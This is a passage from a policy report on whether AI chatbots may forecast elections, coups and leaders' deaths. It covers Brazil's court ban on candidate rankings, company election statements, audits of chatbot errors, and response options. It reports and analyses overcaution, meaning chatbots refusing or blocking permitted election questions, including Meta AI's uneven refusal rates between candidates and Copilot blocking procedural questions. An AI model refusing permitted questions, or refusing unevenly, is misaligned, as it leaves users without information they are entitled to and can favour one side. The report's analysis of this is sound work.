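- give opinions, indicate an electoral preference, recommend a vote, or favour or disfavour anyone politically, directly or indirectly, including through automated answers.

The same paragraph bans sexual images of candidates and campaign material that amounts to political violence against women. It gives no start or end date, and the resolution took effect on publication. Richter (2026) reported in *Electoral Court approves restrictions on AI use in 2026 elections* that the court wanted to keep algorithms from interfering with voters' free choice.

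The resolution sets no specific penalty for breaking this ban. The election lawyer Fernando Neisser says in Courthouse News' *Brazil court bans AI chatbots from offering election advice* that the court may explain how to apply a law, but can't use a resolution to create offences or punishments that the law doesn't contain. That gives companies an argument against any fine. The resolution also makes internet companies jointly liable if they fail to remove prohibited AI-generated content promptly, but this seems aimed at posts that circulate online, not answers in a private conversation.

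Companies must also file a compliance plan with deadlines and measurable indicators. Those that don't can't register to sell paid promotion of campaign content. This has little effect on OpenAI, whose plan rules out political advertising on ChatGPT.

Critics object to the rules for different reasons. Michelotti and Dourado (2026), in *Brazil Is Preparing for Its First Real AI Election*, complain that the court has become the country's main AI regulator because Congress hasn't passed a general law, and that the resolution never defines a chatbot. The free-expression group Artigo 19 (2026) saw progress in the final text but also ambiguities and gaps. Erikson (2026), in *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters. Let's Regulate Accordingly*, thinks a blanket ban deprives people of advice suited to their interests and knowledge, and would prefer independent audits of chatbots' voting advice.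 Audits would suit forecasts even better, because an auditor can compare forecasts with election results.

A company can add instructions or a filter for Brazilian users without retraining its model, and Meta AI was already blocking election questions in March 2026. Companies may therefore not need a separate version of a model just for an election, which João Victor Archegas of the Institute for Technology and Society in Rio (ITS Rio) told Courthouse News would be hard for them to create.

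### What the chatbots did before the October vote

Weeks after the rules took effect, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini all named the best candidates when the news agency AFP asked them to, according to The Star's *Chatbots at the ballot box* (2026). ChatGPT's "technically" best options included Tarcísio de Freitas, the governor of São Paulo, who had ruled out running for president. President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva ranked between second and fifth, and his main rival, Flávio Bolsonaro, ranked last or didn't appear. OpenAI replied that it trains ChatGPT not to favour candidates, and Google said Gemini's answers don't necessarily reflect the company's views. The election lawyer Diogo Rais told AFP that the court could impose a daily fine, but that a company could challenge the amount.

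ITS Rio tracked seven chatbots more systematically, asking questions such as who to vote for and which candidate would be best on crime or health. ITS Rio's *Boca de IA* (2026) describes the first round of questions, in March, before the rules were published. ITS Rio repeated the round in May, and Terra's *Quem é o melhor candidato?* (2026) reports the July round. The table gives the share of answers that ranked candidates.

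| Chatbot | March | May | July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta AI | 0% | 100% | 97% |
| ChatGPT | 82% | 91% | 94% |
| Gemini | 91% | 91% | 82% |
| Perplexity | 100% | 91% | 76% |
| Grok | 100% | 82% | 100% |
| Claude | 17% | 55% | 100% |
| DeepSeek | 73% | 36% | 85% |
| Average | 66% | 78% | 90% |

Chatbots ranked candidates more often after the court banned the practice, but the ban may not have caused the increase. Meta had replaced its model in April, which may explain why Meta AI stopped blocking election questions. The July round also covered governors' races nationwide instead of in five states, and chatbots ranked candidates for governor in 93% of answers, compared with 81% for president.

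ITS Rio also defines ranking very broadly. It counts any ordered list, even one that follows the polls, and in July it counted answers that presented one name as the favourite or mentioned only a few candidates without explaining the choice. Claude, for example, began every answer about the best candidate by declining to give an opinion, but ITS Rio counted the overview that followed as a ranking.

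Studies closer to the vote had mixed results. In September, *Ferramentas de IA sugerem candidatos e podem influenciar decisão do eleitor* (Panho, 2026) reported that chatbots still suggested candidates, based on an analysis of 18,360 answers. On the eve of the first round on 4 October, researchers at the Fundação Getulio Vargas, a Brazilian university, found that chatbots avoided recommending anyone. But Lula's name came first in 98.7% of the answers that mentioned both Lula and Bolsonaro, as reported in *IAs não dizem em quem votar, mas quase sempre citam Lula primeiro* (Caparroz, 2026). According to the article, this isn't a sign of political preference. Any answer that names both has to put one first, though a company could easily vary the order.

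By then OpenAI, Google, Meta, X and other companies had filed compliance plans with the court. OpenAI listed safeguards against recommending votes or favouring candidates, and warned that they couldn't eliminate every error, according to Terra's *Empresa criadora do ChatGPT apresenta plano de conformidade para as Eleições 2026* (2026). Prosecutors were also investigating large technology companies and asked the court about its meetings with AI platforms, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Procuradoria investiga atuação de big techs e pede informações ao TSE* (2026).

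### The fine against Meta

The court punished one company that runs a chatbot, but under a different article. Lula's coalition complained that Meta was restricting its content, and in October the court ordered Meta to treat the candidates equally or pay R$500,000 a day, according to Último Segundo's *Eleições* (2026). One of the 17 orders required Meta AI to apply the same criteria to both presidential candidates. *TSE condena Meta a pagar R$ 7,5 milhões por falhas eleitorais* (Emerenciano, 2026) reported that the judges unanimously fined Meta R$7.5 million on 10 November, after the run-off.

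Meta's own data showed that, before it made corrections, Meta AI refused 24.7% of requests about one candidate and 98.1% of requests about the other. The summary of the TSE's ruling, *Representação nº 0602746-69.2026.6.00.0000* (2026), gives these figures without specifying which candidate each refers to. The court fined Meta for complying late and incompletely with the orders as a whole, most of which concerned advertising and social media posts, and for submitting poor reports, some of which were in a foreign language or gave only combined figures. It did not find that Meta intended to favour either candidate.

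The case shows that refusing to answer isn't always neutral. Suppose a filter blocks "Will Bolsonaro win?" because the surname appears in many questions about the criminal case against the candidate's father, but allows "Will Lula win?" The company would then be publishing a forecast for only one candidate, which is harder to defend than answering both questions or neither.

### Whether a probability is a ranking or a poll

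A chatbot that gives one candidate in a run-off a 55% chance implies 45% for the other, so it ranks them even if it names only one. In May, when asked about the best candidate for governor of São Paulo, Perplexity called Freitas the strongest name and cited an 82.5% chance from a prediction market. ITS Rio considered the probability an implicit ranking and the phrase "strongest name" an implicit recommendation. It also objected to the source, because Brazil had banned election contracts on prediction markets in April.

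There are good arguments for reading the ban more narrowly. The resolution lists "rank" with "recommend", "suggest" and "prioritise", all of which involve steering a voter towards someone, and the judge who drafted it described the paragraph as a ban on recommending candidates. The resolution's definition of AI mentions predictions as well as recommendations, but the ban doesn't mention predictions. If every ordering counted as ranking, a chatbot couldn't repeat an official poll that any newspaper may print.

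The question the user asked should matter too. Perplexity gave a probability to someone who wanted to know which candidate was best, which makes popularity look like a reason to vote for Freitas. The same figure would have answered the question if the user had asked who was going to win. All of ITS Rio's questions were about candidates, voting choices or trust in the voting system, so its results don't show how often chatbots give a forecast when users ask who will win.

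The court therefore probably didn't mean to ban forecasts that users ask for. But its wording is broad enough to cover them, and ITS Rio noted that the scope is unclear and that there is no settled case law. A company that doesn't want to become the test case should withhold its own probabilities for Brazilian candidates. The ban on disfavouring candidates could also affect forecasts of a death in office. Lula was 80 and running for another term, so an opponent could have used a chatbot's estimate of his chance of dying against him in the campaign.

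The argument that a probability is an unregistered poll is weaker. Anyone who conducts an election poll for publication in Brazil must register it at least five days before release, according to the TSE's calendar (2026). This duty falls on organisations that survey public opinion, and a company whose model works from existing polls hasn't surveyed anyone. The company would face more legal risk if it counted how its own users said they would vote and gave the model the totals, or if the model generated answers from simulated voters and presented the result as "52% of Brazilians". A chatbot that repeats someone else's poll should check that the poll is registered.

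Companies might also argue that a chatbot's private answer isn't publication. This argument is unlikely to help much when millions of people can get the same answer, and India's law covers dissemination in any manner. Brazil exempts private messages from its campaign rules only when a natural person sends them, so a chatbot's answers don't qualify.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires risk management, documentation and human oversight, among other things, for AI systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems "intended to be used for influencing the outcome of an election or referendum" or how people vote. The provider's instructions, marketing and technical documents determine what a system is intended for, so a general chatbot that says who is likely to win doesn't fall into this category just because its forecast might affect turnout.

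A campaign could bring the same model into the category by using it to build a tool that tells an opponent's supporters their candidate has no chance. The campaign would normally take on the provider's duties because it changed what the system was for. The Act excludes tools whose output voters never see directly, so a party could still use forecasts to decide where to send its volunteers.

The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to delay them until December 2027 at the latest, so the date may have changed. The EU's Digital Services Act may matter more for a chatbot that forecasts elections, because it requires the largest online platforms and search engines to assess and reduce risks to elections, whatever their services are intended for.

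### A procedure for providers

The table gives a cautious reading of the four national rules for a model's own probability that a candidate will win.

| Country | When the rule applies | What it covers | Model's own probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | Day before and day of each round | Polls, comments on them and simulations based on them | Withhold if it relies on polls |
| Italy | Last 15 days | Poll results | Probably allowed if it reveals no poll results |
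| India | First vote until half an hour after the last | Exit polls and, according to the Commission, any prediction | Withhold |
| Brazil | No dates given | Ranking, recommending or favouring candidates | Withhold, though probably not banned |

A provider can apply rules like these in four steps.

1. Locate the user and the contest. A question about an Indian election from someone who appears to be in India calls for India's rule, while the same question from Norway usually doesn't. If the location is unclear, following a two-day embargo costs users very little. Following a five-week one for everybody would deprive many people of a lawful forecast.
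2. Check the dates in local time, including any second round or later phase. ESOMAR and WAPOR, two international associations of researchers and pollsters, have published surveys of embargo laws that help to identify the countries concerned, but the exact hours should come from the election authority. The restriction should switch off automatically when the period ends.
3. Check whether the rule covers polls, predictions or recommendations. A ban on polls may leave room for a forecast based on other evidence, and a ban on recommendations may leave room for both. No rule described here stops a model from estimating the chance of a coup.
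4. Withhold only what the rule covers, and do so for every candidate. The provider should test the same question with each candidate's name and keep the refusal rates separately, in a form it can give to a court in the local language within 48 hours, which is how long Meta had to report what it had done.

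## What AI companies' rules say and what their chatbots do

Where no law restricts election forecasts, each AI company decides whether its chatbot gives them. In 2024 several large companies blocked election questions or sent users elsewhere. Their chatbots now answer far more of these questions, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google didn't say in the election statements they published in 2026 whether a model may give a candidate's chance of winning.

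### Refusals in 2024

Google announced in late 2023 that it would limit the election questions its chatbot answered, and it extended the limits to more countries in 2024. Gemini referred people who asked about a candidate to Google Search. OpenAI had a narrower restriction, under which ChatGPT withheld results and referred users to the Associated Press (AP) and Reuters while officials were still counting votes in the US presidential election.

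The companies had good reason to be cautious, because chatbots then made many mistakes. In AI Democracy Projects' *Seeking Reliable Election Information* (2024), expert raters judged 40% of models' answers to election questions harmful and 39% incomplete. Even GPT-4, which did best, gave inaccurate answers one time in five.

AlgorithmWatch's *Large Language Models Continue To Be Unreliable Concerning Elections* analysed 598,717 responses about three German state elections in September 2024. Google's Gemini chatbot blocked nearly all election questions, but the model answered them through its programming interface (API), which developers use to build it into their own products. The API's answers were inaccurate 45% of the time before the first two elections and 60% of the time before the third.

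Microsoft's Copilot blocked about 35% of questions in August and about 80% after AlgorithmWatch reported its findings to the company. Most of the blocked questions were about voting procedure. Copilot blocked as few as 2% of responses to some prompts about parties and candidates. This pattern is odd if Microsoft aimed to avoid influencing votes, since questions about procedure, unlike many about candidates, have official answers.

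A model that refused to forecast the election didn't necessarily have an implicit forecast. In *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) asked 12 models more than 12,000 questions almost every day from July to November 2024. Many of the models refused to predict the winner, so the researchers tried to infer a prediction by asking how all voters, and each candidate's voters, would answer an exit poll question.

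Suppose a model predicts that 70% of Trump's voters, 30% of Harris's voters and 54% of all voters will say the economy is doing badly. If there are only two candidates and Trump's share is t, then 0.7t + 0.3(1 − t) = 0.54, so t is 60% and the model has implicitly predicted a Trump win. When Cen and colleagues did this calculation for different exit poll questions, the same model's predictions implied a Trump win on some questions and a Harris win on others. All 12 models date from before July 2024, so the results are weak evidence about current ones.

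### The 2026 statements

The clearest change since 2024 is in how ChatGPT handles election night. According to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), updated on 20 October, ChatGPT now shows AP's live vote counts for the United States and Brazil once polls close. Details of US registration, deadlines and polling places come from Democracy Works, a non-profit that compiles them with election officials. OpenAI bans political advertising on ChatGPT and mass-produced campaign messages for or against a candidate. It also prohibits using its products to interfere in elections or discourage people from voting.

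Partial vote counts can mislead because some areas report much earlier than others. A user who sees one is quite likely to ask who will win, and OpenAI doesn't say how ChatGPT should answer.

According to Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (April 2026), the company trains Claude to treat different political viewpoints with equal depth and rigour, and tests this before each launch. Opus 4.7 scored 95% and Sonnet 4.6 scored 96%. Anthropic also tested 300 harmful election requests and 300 legitimate ones, which included creating campaign content. People who ask Claude about registration or polling places see a banner that links to TurboVote, a service run by Democracy Works.

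Anthropic also tested how often Claude searched the web when asked about the midterms, using more than 600 prompts on subjects such as candidates, polling and key races. Opus 4.7 searched 92% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 95%. If the rates are similar for questions about who will win, 5% to 8% of forecasts would rely on training data alone, which may predate the candidates' nominations.

Google's statement has the least about chatbots. Richardson (2026), in *How we’re supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections*, describes adding official voting information and AP's live results to Gemini and to the AI features in Google Search. The rest is about matters such as advertising, security and labelling AI-generated images. The statement covers neither political bias nor forecasts.

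Bernard (2026) compared AI companies' election plans in June, in *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms*, and found that other companies had published less. Meta had issued an election statement but gave no information about safeguards for Meta AI. Microsoft didn't appear to have updated its commitments from the previous election cycle. Perplexity prohibited using its product for political campaigns, and the election information page it had launched in November 2024 was no longer active. xAI, which makes Grok, had no clear election policy, and Bernard cites a San Francisco Standard report that Grok would readily endorse candidates.

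### Applying general rules to a forecast

Companies also publish two kinds of general rules. The first kind, usage policies, restricts what people may do with a product. OpenAI's ban on demobilisation would cover a campaign that used ChatGPT to tell thousands of its opponent's supporters that the race was lost. It wouldn't obviously cover a voter who asks who is ahead, even if the answer persuades them not to vote, because the voter isn't misusing the product.

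OpenAI's rules for the model's own behaviour, published as the Model Spec, are more relevant. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls this OpenAI's formal framework for model behaviour. One of the Spec's principles is to seek the truth together with the user. In its election statement, OpenAI interprets this as keeping ChatGPT objective by default and not concealing relevant facts to nudge people in a particular direction. That is a reason to give an estimate, since a company that withholds one for fear of its effect on turnout is concealing information to influence behaviour. However, a probability is a judgement based on facts, so someone could reasonably argue that the principle only requires ChatGPT to provide the polls.

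Versions of the Model Spec from 2024 and 2025 also rank possible answers. A confident right answer is best, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The ranking works for questions about the date of an election but not for forecasts of its result. A 70% forecast for a candidate who loses may still have been a good one, so it has no clear place in the ranking.

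Anthropic's equivalent is Claude's constitution, which describes the values and character the company wants Claude to have. In the January 2026 version, Anthropic asks Claude to offer balanced information on contested political questions, generally not to volunteer its own opinions about them, to hold calibrated beliefs, and to be open about how confident it is. Estimating a candidate's chance of winning fits the request for calibration and isn't an opinion about who ought to win. A cautious reader might still treat the estimate as a political opinion, particularly if the user seems to want encouragement to vote a certain way. Anthropic also adds instructions on political neutrality to every Claude.ai conversation through the system prompt, the text a model receives before the user's first message.

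These principles favour giving a forecast more than refusing one, but they leave the decision to whoever interprets them. According to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, users and developers can also override most of the Spec's guidelines, so a newspaper could build a forecasting tool on an OpenAI model and a school could build a chatbot that never discusses elections.

### Why companies moved towards answering

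Better accuracy is part of the explanation. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) found factual errors in 6.9% of answers from Google's AI search summaries and 8.2% of ChatGPT's in autumn 2025. It found none in either a few months later, though the later test covered three states instead of six. Chatbots now search the web and can use official data, so companies have less reason to fear that their chatbots will give the wrong election date.

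Companies have also started to count refusals as a fault. Bernard notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both include refusals to discuss political topics in their tests for bias, at a time when conservatives are accusing AI companies of bias against them. Bernard doubts that refusing is a sign of political bias. This objection is fair when a chatbot refuses questions about every party equally, but it doesn't apply to uneven refusals, like Meta AI's in Brazil. A test that compared refusal rates between parties would detect the difference without penalising a company that declined to forecast any race.

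Bias tests may also discourage clear forecasts. Anthropic would give a low score to a model that defended one position at length and the opposing one in a single sentence. That makes sense for arguments about abortion or taxes. But an accurate forecast is often lopsided, and a model trained to treat both sides equally might learn to call every race close. Developers could check for this by comparing the model's forecasts with election results.

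The companies haven't said how much any of these reasons mattered, and demand probably mattered too. Evertune's *What AI models are saying to voters ahead of the midterms* estimates, from a collection of real conversations, that in August 2026 people sent about 40,000 prompts a week about the midterms. Evertune is a marketing company that helps brands appear in chatbots' answers, so it benefits if people think the numbers are large.

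Google treats election questions differently across its products. Around 2 February 2026, according to States United, its search page began to replace AI summaries with a list of links for many election questions. The average answer had been about 225 words long, and the new ones had nine words of text. When Bernard checked in June, ordinary Google searches still left out AI content on elections, while Gemini and AI Mode, a chatbot-like version of Google Search, answered election questions. One possible reason is that people choose to open Gemini, whereas AI summaries appear above search results unasked. When States United asked Google's AI why the format had changed, it mentioned accuracy and advertising revenue, but this is very weak evidence because a model usually has no inside knowledge of such decisions.

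### What chatbots do when asked who will win

Evertune tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and Google's two AI search features in July 2026, and none of them would forecast a winner. Its 63,000 prompts focused on voters' main issues and where parties and candidates stood on them. Evertune doesn't say how many were about who would win, or how it worded those, so the finding could rest on very few answers. In May, Perplexity had quoted a prediction market's figure for a Brazilian candidate.

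Other models gave a forecast in words. Opper's *who will win the midterms 2026*, a page on an AI company's website, reports eight models' answers to the question in its title. All eight said that the Democrats had the advantage but that nobody could name a definite winner yet. Such an answer can't be scored, because it fits both a 55% and a 90% chance of a Democratic win.

Three months after Evertune's test, Wheeler demanded one answer to each question, with no hedging, from ten chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity. All ten picked the Democrats to win Congress, and their predictions for the number of Democratic governors ranged from 24 to 27. The chatbots may have changed since July, but the instruction not to hedge is a simpler explanation for the difference. If so, getting a forecast depends on knowing how to insist on one, which puts less experienced users at a disadvantage.

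Wheeler gave the unanimity little weight and treated the ten answers as a single opinion, because the chatbots had all drawn on the same few sources. Asking for a single name also left out the most useful information, how likely the Democrats were to win.

Without the polls and markets, six of the ten chatbots predicted that the Republicans would keep the Senate. In Opper's *AI Roundtable Poll*, the answer from Grok 4 Fast, an older model, was out of date and wrongly stated that the Democrats had won the 2024 presidential election. It predicted that the Republicans would win the Senate because they would benefit from being in opposition. A user who saw only the prediction wouldn't have known about the error.

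Voting Monitor has the most data, almost 275,000 responses by 1 November, but it asked chatbots which candidate suited a voter's priorities. In the Maine Senate race, the Democrat Troy Jackson led the polls by 0.7 points, while the chatbots named the Republican Susan Collins more often, by 12 points. In seven of the eight races with polls, the chatbots' choices were more lopsided than the polls. The totals depend on which priorities the researchers asked about, so they don't show that the chatbots expected easy wins.

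The data do show that chatbots differ consistently from one another. *AI chatbots are weighing in on Senate races from Alaska to Maine* (2026), published by Voting Monitor's owner, the news site Alaska News, summarises two months of answers on six Senate races. Grok named the Republican 52% of the time, compared with 40% to 43% for the other three chatbots. When a Texas voter's main concern was the cost of living, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini chose the Democrat in 222 of 230 answers, and Grok chose the Republican in 79 of 80. Nobody has tested whether these chatbots disagree as much about who will win.

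As with Wheeler's test, the format of the question seems to matter. Evertune found that chatbots wouldn't name anyone when asked "who should I vote for". When Voting Monitor described a voter's priority and offered a lettered list of candidates, chatbots sometimes replied with a single letter. A company that forbids its model to name a favourite should test multiple-choice versions of the question too.

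### What the 2026 audits measured

Several organisations checked chatbots' election answers for errors in 2026. Their headline figures range from 0% to 90%, mainly because they asked different questions and defined failure differently.

States United asked ChatGPT and Google's AI summaries about topics such as registration, election dates and candidates, and counted only wrong statements as errors. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) asked six models about voting rules in ten states, and also failed answers that left out a deadline or step the voter needed. It chose states with recent changes or disputes, where models were more likely to be out of date.

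*New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) describes a study of seven AI products and 63 close races. The Washington Post had chatbots write 3,000 voter guides, according to *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026). The highest figure comes from a Forum AI study, which Bloomberg Law covered in May in *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). The study tested four chatbots on the news, and experts judged more than 12,500 responses, according to Anchor Change's *Voters are using AI to fact check*, written by one of those experts.

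| Reported by | What the chatbots had to do | What counted as failure | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| States United | Answer common voter questions in three states | A factual error | 0% |
| Gardner | Answer questions about how to vote | An outdated or inaccurate fact | 13.9% |
| de la Fuente and colleagues | Explain voting rules in ten states, in English | An incomplete, outdated or wrong answer | 29% |
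| Wilkins | Find the congressional district for an address | Not finding a district | 48% |
| Bloomberg Law | Answer questions about elections in the news | A fault in accuracy, bias or choice of sources | 90% |

In the 48% of cases that Wilkins's article counts as errors, the chatbot didn't find a district. In the other 52%, it gave the wrong district 22% of the time, or in about 11% of all attempts. In Forum AI's study, nearly 36% of election answers contained a factual error, so most of the failures must have involved bias or sources, which are harder to judge objectively.

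A model can be very good at refusing to write election misinformation and still give voters outdated information, such as last year's deadline. In Anthropic's own test of harmful and legitimate requests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 responded appropriately 99.8% of the time. But De la Fuente and colleagues rated only 64% of the same model's English answers accurate and complete, compared with 89% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Gardner reports that Claude was wrong or out of date in one out of three answers about voting.

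None of these figures measures the accuracy of forecasts. Gardner's study included questions about projected winners, taken from Google's most common autocomplete suggestions, which is some evidence that people look for forecasts. But Gardner lists no result for those questions.

Some of the errors would still spoil a forecast. The Post found that ChatGPT's guide for a Missouri voter included a Senate seat that wasn't up for election, so any probability for that race would have been meaningless. In States United's test, ChatGPT left candidates out of 88.9% of its answers about who was running for governor. If a model omits a candidate with a 10% chance and makes the other candidates' chances add up to 100%, it must overstate at least one of those chances. A model should check the list of candidates before it estimates anyone's chances.

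Chatbots' answers also varied with the language of the question. De la Fuente and colleagues found that 71% of English answers were accurate and complete, compared with 55% of Spanish ones. In Gardner's study, 32% of Spanish questions about voting produced a refusal, an error message or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. If a company decided that its chatbot should forecast elections, the chatbot might still refuse more often in Spanish than in English.

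Auditors also need to test the product that people use. De la Fuente and colleagues tested five of their six models through an API, and note that the consumer versions may have different instructions and filters. Gemini's chatbot and API behaved in opposite ways in 2024, so an API test could easily mislead auditors about whether a chatbot forecasts elections. De la Fuente and colleagues also ran each prompt only once, although a model may answer differently the next time.

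### Coups and leaders' deaths

None of these audits included questions about the chance of a coup or of a leader dying in office, and the three companies' election statements don't cover either subject. The closest result is from AlgorithmWatch, which found in 2024 that all the models it tested reliably recognised and rebutted calls for violence against politicians. That doesn't show how a chatbot would answer someone who asks whether an 84-year-old president will survive the year, because that question isn't a call for violence.

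Companies' general rules cover helping people carry out acts such as coups, not predicting them. Claude's constitution requires Claude to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately. Anthropic reasons that people who tried this in the past needed many others to cooperate, and that Claude should refuse as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. This clearly rules out helping plotters recruit officers, but it gives no reason to withhold an estimate of a country's yearly coup risk from an aid agency. A conditional forecast that names the military unit plotters would need is harder to classify.

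Usage policies against violence rule out assessing how vulnerable a leader is to attack, but they don't obviously apply to estimating the leader's chance of dying. A filter that reacts to words such as "president" and "die" could block both kinds of request. Nobody outside the companies knows how often this happens.

An auditor could check in an afternoon whether a chatbot gives coup forecasts, although checking their accuracy would take years. The auditor could ask each product about several countries and leaders, in more than one language, and record whether it gave a number, a description, a referral or a refusal. With about 200 answers in each language, the audit would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between refusal rates of 10% and 20%. Stanford's *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* already plans to compare which election questions different models will answer, and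 it could add questions about coups and deaths in office.

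## How to choose and write the answer

The companies' published rules leave most of these questions open, so whoever sets a model's behaviour has to choose between five responses. The model can refuse, refer the user to another source, quote published odds, give a range, or give its own number with reasons.

| Response | What it protects against | What it costs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Any influence on voters, officers or attackers | Users can't prepare | The model refuses for one candidate and answers for another |
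| Referral | The company becoming the source of an influential number | Users have to search again | The model names no source, or one that makes no forecast |
| Published odds, with their source | The model's own errors and bias | No answer for events without a market | The price is wrong, or is about a different event |
| Range | False confidence | Harder to act on and to score | The range is so wide that it fits any outcome |
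| Own number with reasons | Vague answers that nobody can check | The company has to answer for the number | The number depends on a bad source or on the user's wording |

Refusal is the only response that prevents a forecast from influencing anyone, but it can cost users money. If a refusal leaves the aid agency described earlier relying on an estimate of a 2% chance of a coup attempt instead of 9%, the agency doesn't move its stores and is $40,000 worse off on average. Refusing makes sense when an attacker could use the answer and few other people need it, as with questions about a leader's guards.

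A referral helps only if the model names a source that answers the question. States United found that AI platforms directed voters to their state's official election website less than half the time, and even that website wouldn't help someone who wants to know who is ahead. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (Parikh, Cen and Podimata, 2026) quotes a 2024 refusal in which Claude 3 Haiku recommended "authoritative and nonpartisan sources" without naming any. For a coup in a small country, there may be no published forecast to recommend.

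ChatGPT already quotes published odds for football. During the World Cup semi-finals it showed Kalshi prices that gave France about a 60% chance of beating Spain, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is showing Kalshi’s World Cup odds inside ChatGPT*. OpenAI hadn't disclosed whether either company had paid the other, which users would need to know before trusting a similar feature for elections. Odds can also be badly wrong. ABC News' *2026's elections could test how heavy trading on prediction markets affects races* (2026) reports that prediction markets heavily favoured a candidate who lost a 2026 primary for governor of Wisconsin, though the polls there were far off too.

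A range shows how much evidence supports an estimate. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (Dai, Teehan and colleagues, 2026) compares two estimates of 60%, one based on about ten times as much evidence as the other. The first is roughly what one would estimate if the event had happened in 3 of 5 comparable cases, and the second if it had happened in 30 of 50. Their standard deviations are 20 and 7 points. If the event happens in one more case, the first estimate rises to 67% and the second only to 61%. Someone who has to decide today should treat both as 60%, so a range should come with a central figure. Working out the range from past errors or alternative assumptions is better than asking the model how sure it is, because Dai and colleagues found that a model's stated confidence was a noisy guide to its errors.

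### Whether a forecast is an opinion

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, argues that political forecasts lie between opinion and fact, though a company might avoid them because they look like opinions. He thinks companies are mostly right to stop chatbots from taking sides, but regrets that models can't form beliefs on the controversial questions where better thinking might matter most. If companies simply allowed models to have opinions, users might get the views of the company, the government or whoever complained loudest. Alexander suggests instead choosing the method of reasoning that predicts events best, then accepting its predictions. If a user asked how to vote, a model using that method would describe what is likely to happen under each candidate, such as a recession or a boom, and help the user decide which they prefer, without recommending a candidate itself.

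The argument works well for predicting who will win, because the result shows whether the forecast was any good. It is weaker for predicting life under each candidate, since only one takes office and nobody can check the forecast for the other. Alexander also accepts that there is less evidence about how AI forecasters handle long-term or very unusual events. Two AI forecasters gave a 1% and a 2.2% chance of a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI development, a cause Alexander supports. Alexander decided that the question was probably outside what they are good at, and admitted that this looked bad in an essay about other people failing to trust them.

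Critics can reply that choosing which events to forecast is political. If a model estimates the chance of a recession under each candidate but gives no forecast for child poverty, it makes the economy look like the main issue, even if every number is accurate. Leaving the choice to prediction markets doesn't solve this, because traders choose what they like to bet on. According to Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything?* (2026), sports account for roughly 90% of trading on Kalshi, and sports, cryptocurrency prices and elections together account for over 80% on Polymarket.

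This reply is weaker for a chatbot that forecasts only when asked, because the user has chosen the event. But the company still decides which questions the model refuses, which forecasts it volunteers and how it interprets vague questions. If a user asks whether the president will seize power, a model that counts only the use of troops will give a lower probability than one that also counts cancelling an election. The company can limit its influence by writing rules for these decisions before a race begins and applying them to every party and country. It can also tell the model not to volunteer political forecasts.

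Alexander also worries that a company or government might bias its forecasts, and suggests market prices as a neutral reference. Those prices are a useful check for a large election, but not for most coups.

### Choosing by event, audience and date

The table gives reasonable defaults where the law allows them.

| Situation | Response |
|---|---|
| Election, before voting starts | Own number, beside projected vote shares |
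| Election, while people are voting | Referral to voting information and the time of the first results |
| Election, during the count | Official count, with a warning that it is partial |
| Coup in the coming year, for the public | Range around a central figure, starting from a base rate |
| Coup in the coming year, for a vetted analyst | Own number and conditional forecasts |
| Coup attempt under way | Safety information, and no estimate of its chance of success |
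| Leader's death in the coming year | Own number, based on age and confirmed illness |
| A leader's protection | Refusal |

Months before an election, people still have time to prepare for the result, and a forecast is unlikely to decide whether anyone votes, because voters will see plenty of later news. On polling day, the result is hours away and there is little left to prepare, but some people are still deciding whether to vote. There is no good evidence that a chatbot's forecast would keep many of them at home. But users lose so little if the model withholds it for a day that even a small risk justifies doing so.

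People can also use forecasts to support accusations of fraud while votes are being counted. In the 2026 primary for mayor of Los Angeles, market odds favoured the Republican Spencer Pratt to finish second and reach the run-off. ABC News reports that online influencers pointed to those odds when they accused officials of cheating to keep Pratt out. A model that answers questions during a count should explain that odds are neither a poll nor a count of votes, and that an upset isn't evidence of fraud.

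A vetted analyst at an embassy can use more detail about a possible coup than most people can, including how its probability would change if talks with the army failed. A private forecast is also less likely than a public one to help officers coordinate. But anybody can type "I'm an analyst", so the company has to verify the customer's identity when it opens the account. Even a vetted analyst shouldn't get an assessment of how easily someone could attack the president.

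During a coup attempt, officers choosing a side might act on an estimate of the coup's chance of success, though nobody has documented a case of this. But early reports are often wrong, so the estimate would be poor anyway, and residents mainly need to know whether it is safe to go outside.

### Three model answers

Suppose a user asks on 2 May who will win the presidential election in an invented country called Norland. A good answer might be:

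> As of 2 May, Ana Torvald is the favourite. Polls suggest she will get about 52% of the vote to Peter Hask's 48%, which gives her roughly a 75% chance of winning on 12 May, so Hask would still win about one time in four. The vote shares are an average of six national polls from the past week, by four polling companies. At this stage, polls in Norland typically miss the lead by about 5 points, and Torvald's lead is only 4. If her lead fell to 1 point, her chance would drop to a little under 60%. If it grew to 8, her chance would be about 90%. None of these polls covers last night's debate.

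The answer gives both the vote share and the chance of winning because people who see only the chance tend to expect a landslide. The chance comes from the formula for elections, with a standard deviation of 6 points to allow for the ten days left. A real answer should also name the polls and link to them.

The second user lives in Karvia, where the president has just dismissed the head of the army, and asks whether there will be a coup:

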